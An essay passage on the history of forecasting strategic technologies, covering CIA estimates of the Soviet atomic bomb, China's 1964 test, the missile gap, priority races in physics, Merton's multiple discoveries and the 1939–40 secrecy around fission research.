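The intelligence officers took the calcium seriously. In 1948 British and American officers planned to have an agent at Bitterfeld contaminate it with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well, to ruin the Soviet reactors. Distillation then stopped for a year, and the agent lost his nerve. Lowenhaupt shows that the CIA's estimators included the calcium reports in their estimates but relied on the ore figures instead when the two conflicted, although Burr writes that they failed to consider the reports. By mid-1949 enough calcium had been delivered to produce 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts assumed one large reactor instead of two.

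Hillenkoetter warned in a 1948 memorandum that earlier estimates of Soviet ore reserves were too low. He raised the estimate of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 but did not change the estimated date of their first bomb.

It is less clear that the ore shortage should have affected that date at all. The 514 tons of oxide contained over 400 tons of uranium, and the analysts thought two large reactors would need only 200 tons for their first load, so by the CIA's own figures the Soviets already had enough to start. The shortage might have limited how many bombs they could build later, but it was a poor reason to think the first one was far off.

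### Half a year and three years

The analysts calculated the earliest date for a Soviet bomb by assuming that the Soviets would work as fast as the Americans had. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942 and the first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, just over 31 months later. In June 1947 the analysts thought the Soviets had no more than a very small reactor. They added 31 months and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

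The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946. If the analysts had counted from that day, they would have predicted a test on 8 August 1949, three weeks before the real date. The match is partly luck, because the two programmes differed in many ways, but the method was sound and most of the error came from the starting date.

In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits that seemed to come straight from theory. In February 1947 they sent more realistic ones, a clue that they might have run a reactor by then. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues noticed the change but thought it came from a smaller experiment without a full chain reaction.

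A mistake of several months about the reactor is too small to explain the forecast of a bomb in mid-1953. To get that date from a reactor in mid-1947, the analysts had to assume that the Soviets would take more than twice as long as the Americans to go from a reactor to a bomb. They were counting on the ore shortage and export controls on vacuum pumps and other equipment to slow the Soviets down. In March 1948 they reported that Soviet atomic plants were near the limit of their capacity for lack of laboratory equipment. But the Soviets could make the embargoed equipment themselves, and Lowenhaupt thinks this is largely what happened.

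The analysts also missed some of the advantages of coming second. The Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work. They could read an official American history of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945, and had recruited German specialists. They also had spies in the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. As late as 1950, the CIA thought this espionage had not helped the Soviets.

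Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. If he is right, they would otherwise have tested their first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, close to the dates that Szilard, Bethe and Seitz gave. Those physicists may therefore have judged Soviet science and industry about correctly but not known about the spies. Even without the spies, the CIA's estimate of mid-1953 would have been about two years too late.

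The analysts didn't know which kind of reactor the Soviets had chosen either. Heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen, can replace graphite in a reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but didn't know that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Lowenhaupt thought the analysts should have worked this out from the calcium, because the Soviets were demanding a purity that a graphite reactor needed and a heavy-water reactor did not.

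Perhaps nobody spent enough time on the problem. The office that wrote the CIA's estimates issued about eighty between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office was busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections.

### Secrecy, five years and Stalin

Gordin puts much of the blame on secrecy. Groves knew that the United States and Britain had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. This was one of the most closely guarded secrets of the period, so most people who forecast the Soviet bomb could not take it into account. Physicists like Bethe had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them quite capable of building a bomb. Secrecy rules and mistrust kept American agencies from combining such information. Each service could also find evidence for the date that suited it. The Air Force, which would deliver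 the bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, and the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected one later.

The United States had no easy way to check Soviet progress on the bomb. The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet statements were no help. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". He had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, because Americans who believed him might be less likely to attack while the Soviets still had no bomb. Soviet announcements about the satellite, by contrast, turned out to be largely honest.

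Gordin's second explanation concerns the phrase "five years". People applied it to different milestones, from a working reactor to a stockpile, and they kept moving it forward. Those who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. He notes that the CIA's two dates in 1948 both fit the pattern, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American bombs and mid-1953 was five years after the estimate. The CIA's fit may be a coincidence, because mid-1950 also follows from the 31-month calculation. But he is right that agreement on a number can be misleading. Two people who say five years, one because of Soviet physics and the other because of Soviet industry, don't confirm each other's reasoning.

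He also argues that everyone failed to account for Stalin. Groves looked at the ruined Soviet economy and concluded that it could not build a nuclear industry under normal circumstances. But Stalin could take resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest, strip factories from Eastern Europe, and send prospectors across Central Asia. The obstacles Groves named, such as the uranium shortage and the poor state of heavy industry, did slow the Soviets more than the physics did, but he misjudged how much force Stalin would use to overcome them.

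Groves told the House of Representatives in October 1945 that whether the Soviet Union took five years or twenty to build a bomb would depend on how "all-out" its effort was. By his reckoning, an all-out effort would have succeeded around October 1950, fourteen months after the actual Soviet test and earlier than Szilard's date. Groves had identified the right condition but underestimated the chance that Stalin would meet it. A month later he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years.

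The evidence is mixed for Gordin's most surprising finding, that people with more secret information made worse forecasts. The comparison between Groves and Szilard in 1945 supports it, and so does Oppenheimer's guess. But Bethe also knew a lot, and his forecast was one of the best. In 1948 Compton and William Laurence, a journalist who had reported on the project from the inside, both predicted 1952, although Compton knew far more. The British committee also had secret information, and its date of January 1951 was closer than Laurence's.

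The timing of the forecasts also matters. Forecasts of about five years made in 1945 and 1946 implied a date of 1951, and similar forecasts made in 1948 implied 1952 or 1953. The forecasters were few and not a random sample, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from a habit of always saying five years.

The finding seems more secure if it is limited to secret information about a rival's obstacles, which leads forecasters to predict a later date but not necessarily a more accurate one. Groves's best secret information was about an obstacle facing the Soviets, and he had nothing comparable about how they were getting around it. Secret information about the ore in the Urals would have helped him.

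In October 1949, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months and that he didn't think it had been taken by surprise. He was comparing the test with mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought possible. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the date it had thought most probable, mid-1953. Another senator called it "a very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield was more sympathetic, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries.

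### China in 1964

American officials judged China's progress more accurately, largely because they had photographs. In July 1963 the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* reported that new evidence, mainly from photography, had revealed a more ambitious programme than the agencies had thought likely.

Even so, their next forecast was wrong. On 26 August 1964 the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. The analysts could see that a test site at Lop Nor, in the western desert, was nearly ready, but they doubted that China had enough fissile material. As with the calcium, they gave more weight to an estimated shortage than to evidence of the rival's activity.

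Over the next few weeks officials changed their minds. On 15 September John McCone, the CIA's director, and the secretaries of state and defense discussed the need for another U-2 flight over the site, according to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). On 29 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said publicly that China might set off its first bomb "in the near future". Realtime1960s' *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964) adds that officials thought the test could come as soon as that Thursday, 1 October. China tested the bomb on 16 October. It used uranium-235, according to the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), so China did have enough fissile material.

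Rusk's forecast was a success, but it was easier to make than the one the analysts attempted in 1948. He had to recognise a finished test site a few weeks before its use, whereas they had to predict years ahead how fast an industry would grow. Nobody had photographed the Soviet test site in 1949. If someone had, the CIA might well have given a similar warning that August, even though its earlier estimates had been poor.

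### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the secret Gaither Report warned Eisenhower that Soviet missiles could soon threaten American bombers on the ground. If the Soviets had enough missiles to destroy the bombers before they took off, the United States could not strike back.

Daniel Ellsberg recalled the forecasts he read while working at RAND in the summer of 1958. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, or perhaps as early as 1959 with a crash effort, and thousands later in the 1960s.

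The Soviets had decided in 1958 against a large force of their first missile, which was enormous, expensive to base and slow to prepare for launch. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and many Americans believed him. A National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, which drew on photographs from the first spy satellites, lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg later gave the true number as four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

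The analysts were right that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the three years after it first tested one, but they wrongly assumed that it would. Soviet capability was good evidence that Sputnik was coming, because the Soviets had said they meant to launch a satellite and needed only one rocket. It was much weaker evidence that they would build a fleet of missiles, which would have been very expensive and soon out of date.

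American analysts had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957 they predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 the Soviets had about thirty M-4s, the jet bombers that worried Americans most, and they built only 93 in all.

### Racing alone

Critics of the Manhattan Project and of the American missile programme argue that in both cases the United States made an all-out effort to beat a rival that was not making one. The United States spent about 0.4% of its national income on the bomb in the project's peak year. Without the fear of Germany, the critics argue, it would probably not have made this effort in wartime and would have found it hard to justify afterwards, so nuclear weapons might have arrived as much as a decade later. Without the belief in a missile gap, large missile forces might have come about five years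 later. On this view, both alarms mainly made dangerous weapons arrive sooner. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues at RAND had made the world less safe by working obsessively against an illusory threat.

The dates are guesses, but the argument about the bomb is stronger than it may seem. The Soviets learned a lot from the American project through spies and published reports, so a slower American project would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb too. But British scientists had shown by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Soviet physicists were working on one by the middle of the war. Somebody would have built one eventually, and the outcome might have been worse if Stalin had got it first.

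The usual reply is that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. Suppose an American official in 1942 thought there was a one in ten chance of Hitler getting the only atomic bombs in the world. He could sensibly spend 0.4% of the national income to prevent it, even though the threat was probably imaginary. He couldn't know, as historians now do, that Germany had given up. Houghton, the historian who doubted the CIA's account of Sputnik, calls the opening chapter of his dissertation on American atomic intelligence "A Reasonable Fear".

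This seems right about the decision to start the Manhattan Project, although if the critics are correct about its effects, the harm it did mattered more than the money spent. It applies less well to the missile gap. Army and Navy intelligence disputed the high estimates at the time, and the U-2 photographs had already given Eisenhower reason to doubt them.

The reply also can't justify continuing unchanged once the alarm has proved false. Work at Los Alamos continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. American officials knew by autumn 1961 that the United States was well ahead in missiles, but by 1967 it had deployed a thousand of a newer type, the Minuteman.

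## How do races in fundamental physics differ from the bomb and satellite races?

A priority race in physics ends when somebody publishes a convincing result, whereas the United States kept building missiles after it knew it was far ahead. Physicists also tend to race towards discoveries with no obvious military use, but these races can still lead to weapons, as the one that produced the discovery of fission did.

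### Four races

After Rutherford predicted the neutron in 1920, his colleague James Chadwick looked for it on and off for years. In 1930 Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker, working in Germany, bombarded beryllium with alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei, and found that it gave off very penetrating radiation. They took this for gamma rays, a form of high-energy light. On 18 January 1932 Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported from Paris that the radiation knocked protons out of paraffin wax, but they also took it for gamma rays.

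Light can push a proton only weakly because a proton is so heavy. Gamma rays would have needed about 50 million electronvolts each to make the protons move as fast as they did, but the reaction in beryllium could supply no more than about 14 million. Chadwick saw that a neutral particle about as heavy as a proton would explain the collisions, since a particle can pass nearly all its speed to another of similar mass. He sent *Nature* a letter announcing the neutron on 17 February, thirty days after the Paris report.

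In a fuller paper that spring, he calculated its mass. When a particle of mass M and speed V hits a stationary nucleus of mass A head-on, the nucleus moves off at a speed of 2MV/(M + A). Hydrogen has a mass of 1 and nitrogen 14, so hydrogen should move (M + 14)/(M + 1) times as fast as nitrogen, whatever V is. The measured ratio was about 7, which gives M = 1.17, close to the mass of a proton.

Rutherford had specified the target in advance when he suggested the neutron in 1920. Joliot later wrote that the suggestion had escaped most physicists, including himself and his wife, but that physicists at Chadwick's laboratory still had it in mind. A forecaster at the time of Rutherford's suggestion could not have predicted the year of the discovery, although after the Paris report the right explanation was probably only weeks or months away. Nobody saw a strategic use for the neutron until Szilard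 did in 1933.

In November 1974 two American groups found the same particle, now called the J/psi, which is about three times as heavy as a proton. Samuel Ting's group at Brookhaven fired protons at beryllium and saw a sharp peak in its data that autumn, but Ting held the result back for further checks. Burton Richter's group at Stanford was colliding electrons with their antiparticles, and over the weekend of 9 and 10 November it saw the rate of certain collisions jump more than a hundredfold at almost the same energy as Ting's peak. Ting and Richter compared results when Ting came to Stanford for a committee meeting, and they announced the particle on Monday 11 November.

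Theorists had already predicted a fourth kind of quark, called charm, and the J/psi turned out to consist of a charm quark and its antiparticle. But neither group had set out to find it. Richter's group had earlier taken data on both sides of the particle's very narrow energy range and missed it. A physicist who took the theory seriously could have expected particles of this sort, but could not have predicted when they would be found. The discovery also held no strategic interest. Robert Wilson, who directed the laboratory that became Fermilab, told a congressional committee in 1969 that its new accelerator had no direct value for defence.

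The race for high-temperature superconductors was different because its goal was practical. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists had wanted one that worked at higher temperatures for decades, and most were looking among metals. In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity in a copper oxide at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. The previous record was 23. A French group had already made the same kind of material but hadn't tested it at low temperatures.

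The race began seriously only after other laboratories confirmed the result at the end of that year. Early in 1987 Paul Chu in Houston and Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama found that a compound containing yttrium superconducted at 93 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain. A group in Beijing announced much the same material within weeks. Chu's manuscript named ytterbium instead of yttrium until shortly before it went to press. He called this a typing error, but rumours about ytterbium had meanwhile reached his rivals.

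Nobody could have predicted when the first high-temperature superconductor would be discovered, but once the discovery was public, it was reasonable to expect further progress within months. Governments immediately saw a strategic use. In July 1987 President Reagan announced a superconductivity programme at a Washington conference that excluded foreigners, largely because of worries about Japan. But the new materials were brittle and hard to make into wire, and they have had far less effect on the balance of power than people expected.

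The Higgs boson was the best-specified target of the four. In 1964 three groups of theorists published, within months of one another, an explanation of how some particles acquire mass. One of them, Peter Higgs, pointed out that it implied a new particle. The theory fixed most of the particle's properties but not its mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could cover the whole plausible range. It took about ten years to build, and Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put the average cost at about $475 million a year. Two teams using the collider announced the particle's discovery on 4 July 2012.

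Outsiders could eventually forecast the date of the Higgs boson's discovery well because it depended on a machine with a published schedule. In 2011 CERN's director said that by the end of 2012 the collider would show whether the particle existed. Earlier forecasts would have been much worse. Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, and CERN's broke down nine days after it started in 2008. Even the particle's existence was open to doubt, and Stephen Hawking lost $100 betting against it. The discovery had no apparent strategic use.

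| Race | Was the target known? | Who paid? | Could rivals watch progress? | What did the winner gain? | When was the impact visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron, 1932 | Yes, but the Paris group had missed the prediction | Universities and donors, with small state grants | Through published papers | Credit and a Nobel Prize | To Szilard in 1933, to many physicists in 1939 |
| J/psi, 1974 | Theorists expected charm, but neither group was looking for it | US government | Hardly at all | Shared credit and a Nobel Prize | In physics within days; no strategic impact |
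| Superconductors, 1986–87 | The goal was known, but not the material | IBM, then mostly governments | Through papers, rumours and press conferences | Credit, patents and, for the first pair, a Nobel Prize | People expected a large impact at once, but most of it never came |
| Higgs boson, 2012 | Yes, except for its mass | Many governments together | Yes, through published schedules and results | Credit; the Nobel Prize went to theorists | In physics at once; no strategic impact |
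| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Physicists thought it possible from 1939 | Governments | Only through spies and scattered clues | Four years as the only country with the bomb | To a few physicists by 1940, to everyone in August 1945 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Governments | Partly, because both sides had announced their plans | Prestige | Within a week |

A physicist gets credit for a result only by publishing it, whereas a government benefits from a bomb by having one and keeping the design secret. Sputnik fell between the two, because the Soviets had to show the world their satellite to gain anything from it but kept the rocket to themselves. Public funding doesn't distinguish the two kinds of race, since governments also paid for most experiments in particle physics.

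### Why the finding is easier to predict than the finder

Coincidences like those of 1964 and 1974 are common in science. In 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries which several people make independently, which he called multiples, are the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a university blog post that quotes his paper at length, gives his most general claim, that every discovery is in principle a multiple, even if only one person seems to have made it. One of his examples was the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished when he died. Other scientists rediscovered them.

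Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough scientists are paying attention to the problem, because if one of them doesn't solve it, another will. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that his own idea was an example of multiple discovery, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

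Suppose five equally good laboratories are working on the same problem, and each has an independent 40% chance of solving it this year. The chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. But the chance that any particular laboratory succeeds first is a fifth of that, about 18%. A forecaster can therefore be nearly sure of the discovery and still have little idea who will make it. The chance that at least two laboratories succeed within the year is 66%.

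This calculation works only if the laboratories fail independently. Between 1934 and 1938, groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris bombarded uranium with neutrons, and all of them misread the products because they shared mistaken beliefs about what could happen to a nucleus. If one such belief can stop all five laboratories, then five laboratories are not much more likely to succeed than one.

Some statistical evidence suggests that discoverers don't work independently. Merton's mathematical model implied that the number of people who make each discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If discoveries had one discoverer on average, only about one in 270 would have five or more. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found that discoveries with many discoverers were more common than the model predicts in four datasets, including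 Merton's own list of 264 multiple discoveries. They rejected his model but thought the results supported his claim that discoveries are inevitable.

Li and colleagues drew one of their collections from 12,564 influential papers with a high disruption index. This index measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the earlier work it builds on. If 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 200 cite only the references, the index is (100 − 20)/(100 + 20 + 200) = 0.25. They counted papers as multiples if the papers scored above 0.2 and had the same most-cited reference.

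But two papers can start from the same place without making the same discovery. The method also treats Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computation as having displaced Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which logicians still use. It can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that a single citation from one twin paper to the other can move the citing paper's index from the maximum, 1, to the minimum, −1. Their alternative measure uses the whole citation network. The ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, though in some cases the same authors had published twice.

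Calling discoveries inevitable is also an overstatement, because lists of discoveries leave out the ones that nobody made. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. He therefore warned against trying to avoid waste by funding only one team to work on an important problem, since the discovery might then not come for a long time. He also thought one scientist of genius could do the work of many lesser ones, in which case losing a single person might delay a discovery considerably.

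Merton also argued that duplication is useful because other scientists may ignore a discovery the first time. Noddack's suggestion that uranium might break into large pieces is a good example. Physicists paid attention only after a second group had better evidence.

The claim that all discoveries are potential multiples, meaning that someone else would have made them if the first discoverer had not, is hard to test. If a discovery has only one discoverer, a supporter can always say that its publication stopped others from making it. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", and suggests looking instead at individual theorems and the people who proved them. The historian Brooke thinks one of Merton's more plausible arguments for the claim was that scientists worry so much about priority, behaving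 as if somebody else were about to make the same discovery.

### What scientists lose by coming second

Scientists worry about being scooped, but they seem to exaggerate the danger. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured it in structural biology, where laboratories work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a shared database, where it stays private until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is public, neither can have copied the other's deposit. The team whose version is released first wins the race.

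Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losing paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals and received 21% fewer citations. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, or 44% of the total, so the winner doesn't take everything. The split also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

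The effect on careers lasted longer. Scientists who had lost a race received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists. On average, they put the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication at 27%; the real figure was about 3%. They expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations, almost three times the real penalty. This weakens Merton's argument from anxiety, since people who overestimate a risk ninefold can't be relied on to judge how many rivals they have. But it doesn't refute the argument, because a discovery is also a potential multiple if a rival would have made it two years later.

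The penalty for coming second may be larger outside structural biology. Bednorz and Müller won the 1987 Nobel Prize for their work on superconductors, and Chu, whose material was far more useful, did not share it. Within structural biology, Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worse. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than those working on less important proteins, and their structures were of significantly lower quality. An outsider should therefore expect the first reports of an important discovery to arrive early and contain mistakes.

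Rivals often can't watch each other's progress, despite science's reputation for openness. In the survey, 80% of the structural biologists said they rarely or never shared their findings before journal publication, and most of the teams that lost a race were close to finishing when they learned they had lost. Scientists keep this kind of secret only until they are ready to claim the credit, whereas in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep a secret indefinitely.

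### How nuclear physics fell silent

Szilard first proposed secrecy in 1935, when he suggested to Frederick Lindemann at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists disliked the idea because they thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent, and considered secrecy alien to science.

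On 2 February 1939, soon after he heard about fission, Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing on the neutrons from fission, and that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he assumed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in March they reported that fission releases neutrons.

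The groups at Columbia University in New York had found the same thing. They sent off their papers on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then urged Fermi to stop the papers from appearing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority vote and asked the journal to wait.

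Szilard's friends now tried to recruit other physicists. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban, proposing that physicists still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed, and Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that the secret would hold.

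Joliot refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, which was a fair judgement about bombs made of natural uranium. He also hoped to develop nuclear power and might have trouble getting money for it if somebody else published first. He doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which as far as he knew was the idea of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. He had also read a false press report that an American group had already announced his team's discovery.

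On 7 April Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish, and the same day his group sent *Nature* its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. After the article appeared on 22 April, George Thomson warned the British government, and German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks the article may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their academy. The French estimate that alarmed these governments was too high. The Columbia groups' estimate of about two neutrons per fission was more accurate, but it made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

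Weart says the campaign came "within an inch of success". It came close to an agreement, but it is less clear that the agreement would have worked. Joliot had already reported in his first paper that fission released neutrons, and German physicists could probably have counted them within months.

Before the war, physicists competed and cooperated at the same time. A member of Joliot's team, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II*, called the team's relationship with Fermi "a kind of collaboration by publication". This collaboration ended in September 1939, when the war began and scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the neutral United States continued to publish.

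Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how a reactor might work, and he persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation. The government left the decision to the scientists, and in April an admiral told them that they could censor themselves if they wished.

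That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but he gave way after the physicist George Pegram, who oversaw the group, asked him too. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It might well have given Germany a reactor sooner, but a bomb would still have required an industry that German leaders decided they lacked the resources to build.

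In May 1940 Louis Turner sent Leo Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish it. But in June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step of the process because they hadn't seen any connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee first. He promised that any paper he held back would eventually be published with its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit, so authors had much less to lose by keeping quiet. Within a few weeks the most sensitive American work on fission had stopped appearing, eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

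In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits without any neutron hitting it. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, considers this a paper of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

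Flyorov's letter may have made little difference, because Soviet spies had reported on the British project the previous autumn. Stalin approved a small programme in September 1942. But Flyorov had good reason to infer secrecy, because Breit could hide the results but not the drop in publications. When a subject that produced about a hundred papers in a year suddenly produces almost none, and its best-known researchers are among those who have stopped publishing, secrecy is the most likely explanation.

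### The runway

By 1942, heavy spending could speed up work on the bomb, which it could not have done ten years earlier. Levin and Maas, writing about artificial intelligence, call this stage the runway, when scientists understand a technology well enough for a massively funded engineering project to finish it within several years instead of a decade or more. They argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Fission was still unknown, so nobody could have said what to spend the money on.

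Levin and Maas explain the change in terms of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem that needs one deep idea after another has a small surface area, so hiring a thousand more physicists may not help much. By 1942, the bomb had a large surface area. Different teams could work on separating uranium-235, building reactors to make plutonium, and designing the weapon. They could also try several separation methods at once, so the project didn't depend on any one of them.

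Governments spend as heavily as the United States did on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme only when they think the strategic stakes are high. Each programme took about 0.4% of American national income in its peak year. Levin and Maas estimate that the same share in 2020 would be about $80 billion a year, nearly 170 times the annual cost of building the Large Hadron Collider. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, cost less than $33 million a year to develop.

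They say the path to the bomb was clear by 1942. Weart's list of the main discoveries suggests that a few people could have seen it two years earlier. By the spring of 1940, physicists knew about carbon and plutonium, and Frisch and Peierls had estimated the critical mass, but none had published these results. Someone who relied on the journals would still have thought the bomb impractical, and the journals would soon be even less informative.

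A technology can be known to be feasible for years before anyone builds it, as satellites were between RAND's 1946 study and Sputnik. Knowing that it is feasible therefore helps mainly to forecast how long a project would take once a government decided to pay for it. Copper-oxide superconductors had no such period of known feasibility before 1986. Their discovery required an inexpensive test of a material that already existed, and a large budget would have helped only if it had paid somebody to try the right oxide.

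Levin and Maas suggest some signs that a technology has reached the runway. Researchers can list the remaining problems, try several solutions to each, and test them quickly. Well-informed people may also change their behaviour, for example when a laboratory suddenly asks for far more money. Flyorov relied on a change in behaviour.

### The open race that led to the bomb

In 1938, a government that watched its rivals for strategic surprises and left fundamental physics to the physicists would have had no warning of nuclear fission. No state was trying to build an atomic bomb, and Hahn and Strassmann didn't know that their chemistry would have military consequences.

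A government also could not have picked out the important physics by asking which results had a military use. The neutron was essential to the bomb, but in February 1932 nobody had reason to think so. In 1987 people made the opposite mistake, expecting superconductors to have an importance they have not had. The J/psi and the Higgs boson have had no strategic impact so far. These four races are not a random sample, but it is safe to say that most discoveries in physics never affect the balance of power. An official who treated every surprising paper as a threat would therefore nearly always be wrong.

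The two kinds of race are better understood as different stages. While the work on fission was open, from January 1939 to about June 1940, anyone who could follow the physics could see that a bomb might be possible. Evidence was easiest to get in this period but also hardest to interpret, and it was not yet strategic warning because hardly anyone had begun to prepare a bomb. By the time governments were preparing, fission papers had stopped appearing in the journals, and outsiders had to rely on spies or on guesses like Flyorov's.

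Success in the open race to study fission was a poor guide to who would win the secret race to build a bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, but Germany never built a bomb. Joliot's group was probably ahead of everyone in the spring of 1939, but France fell in June 1940, and two of the group's members, Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to England with most of the world's heavy water. The United States built the first bomb, and physicists there had learned of fission when Bohr arrived from Denmark in January 1939.

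## How often are major advances foreseen?

Fission surprised even the chemists who discovered it, but few people who had followed the subject closely were surprised by Sputnik. Two cases are too few to show which is more typical, and the best-known argument about experts' technology forecasts is based on only a few more.

### The argument from famous mistakes

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that we shouldn't bet our lives on eminent scientists being right when they declare a technology impossible or remote, because their track record isn't good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had made a similar argument earlier. Both cite Rutherford's "moonshine", Fermi's "remote possibility" and Wilbur Wright, who is supposed to have said in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

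Wright is the most striking example, because few people knew more about flying machines. But the only evidence for the prediction is a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, in which he recalled making the remark to his brother Orville. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) suggests three ways it might not have been a failed forecast. Wright may have made the story up because it flattered him, he may have misremembered it after seven years in a way that made a better story, or he may have said it in frustration without believing it. The last seems most likely, since the brothers built a new glider the following year.

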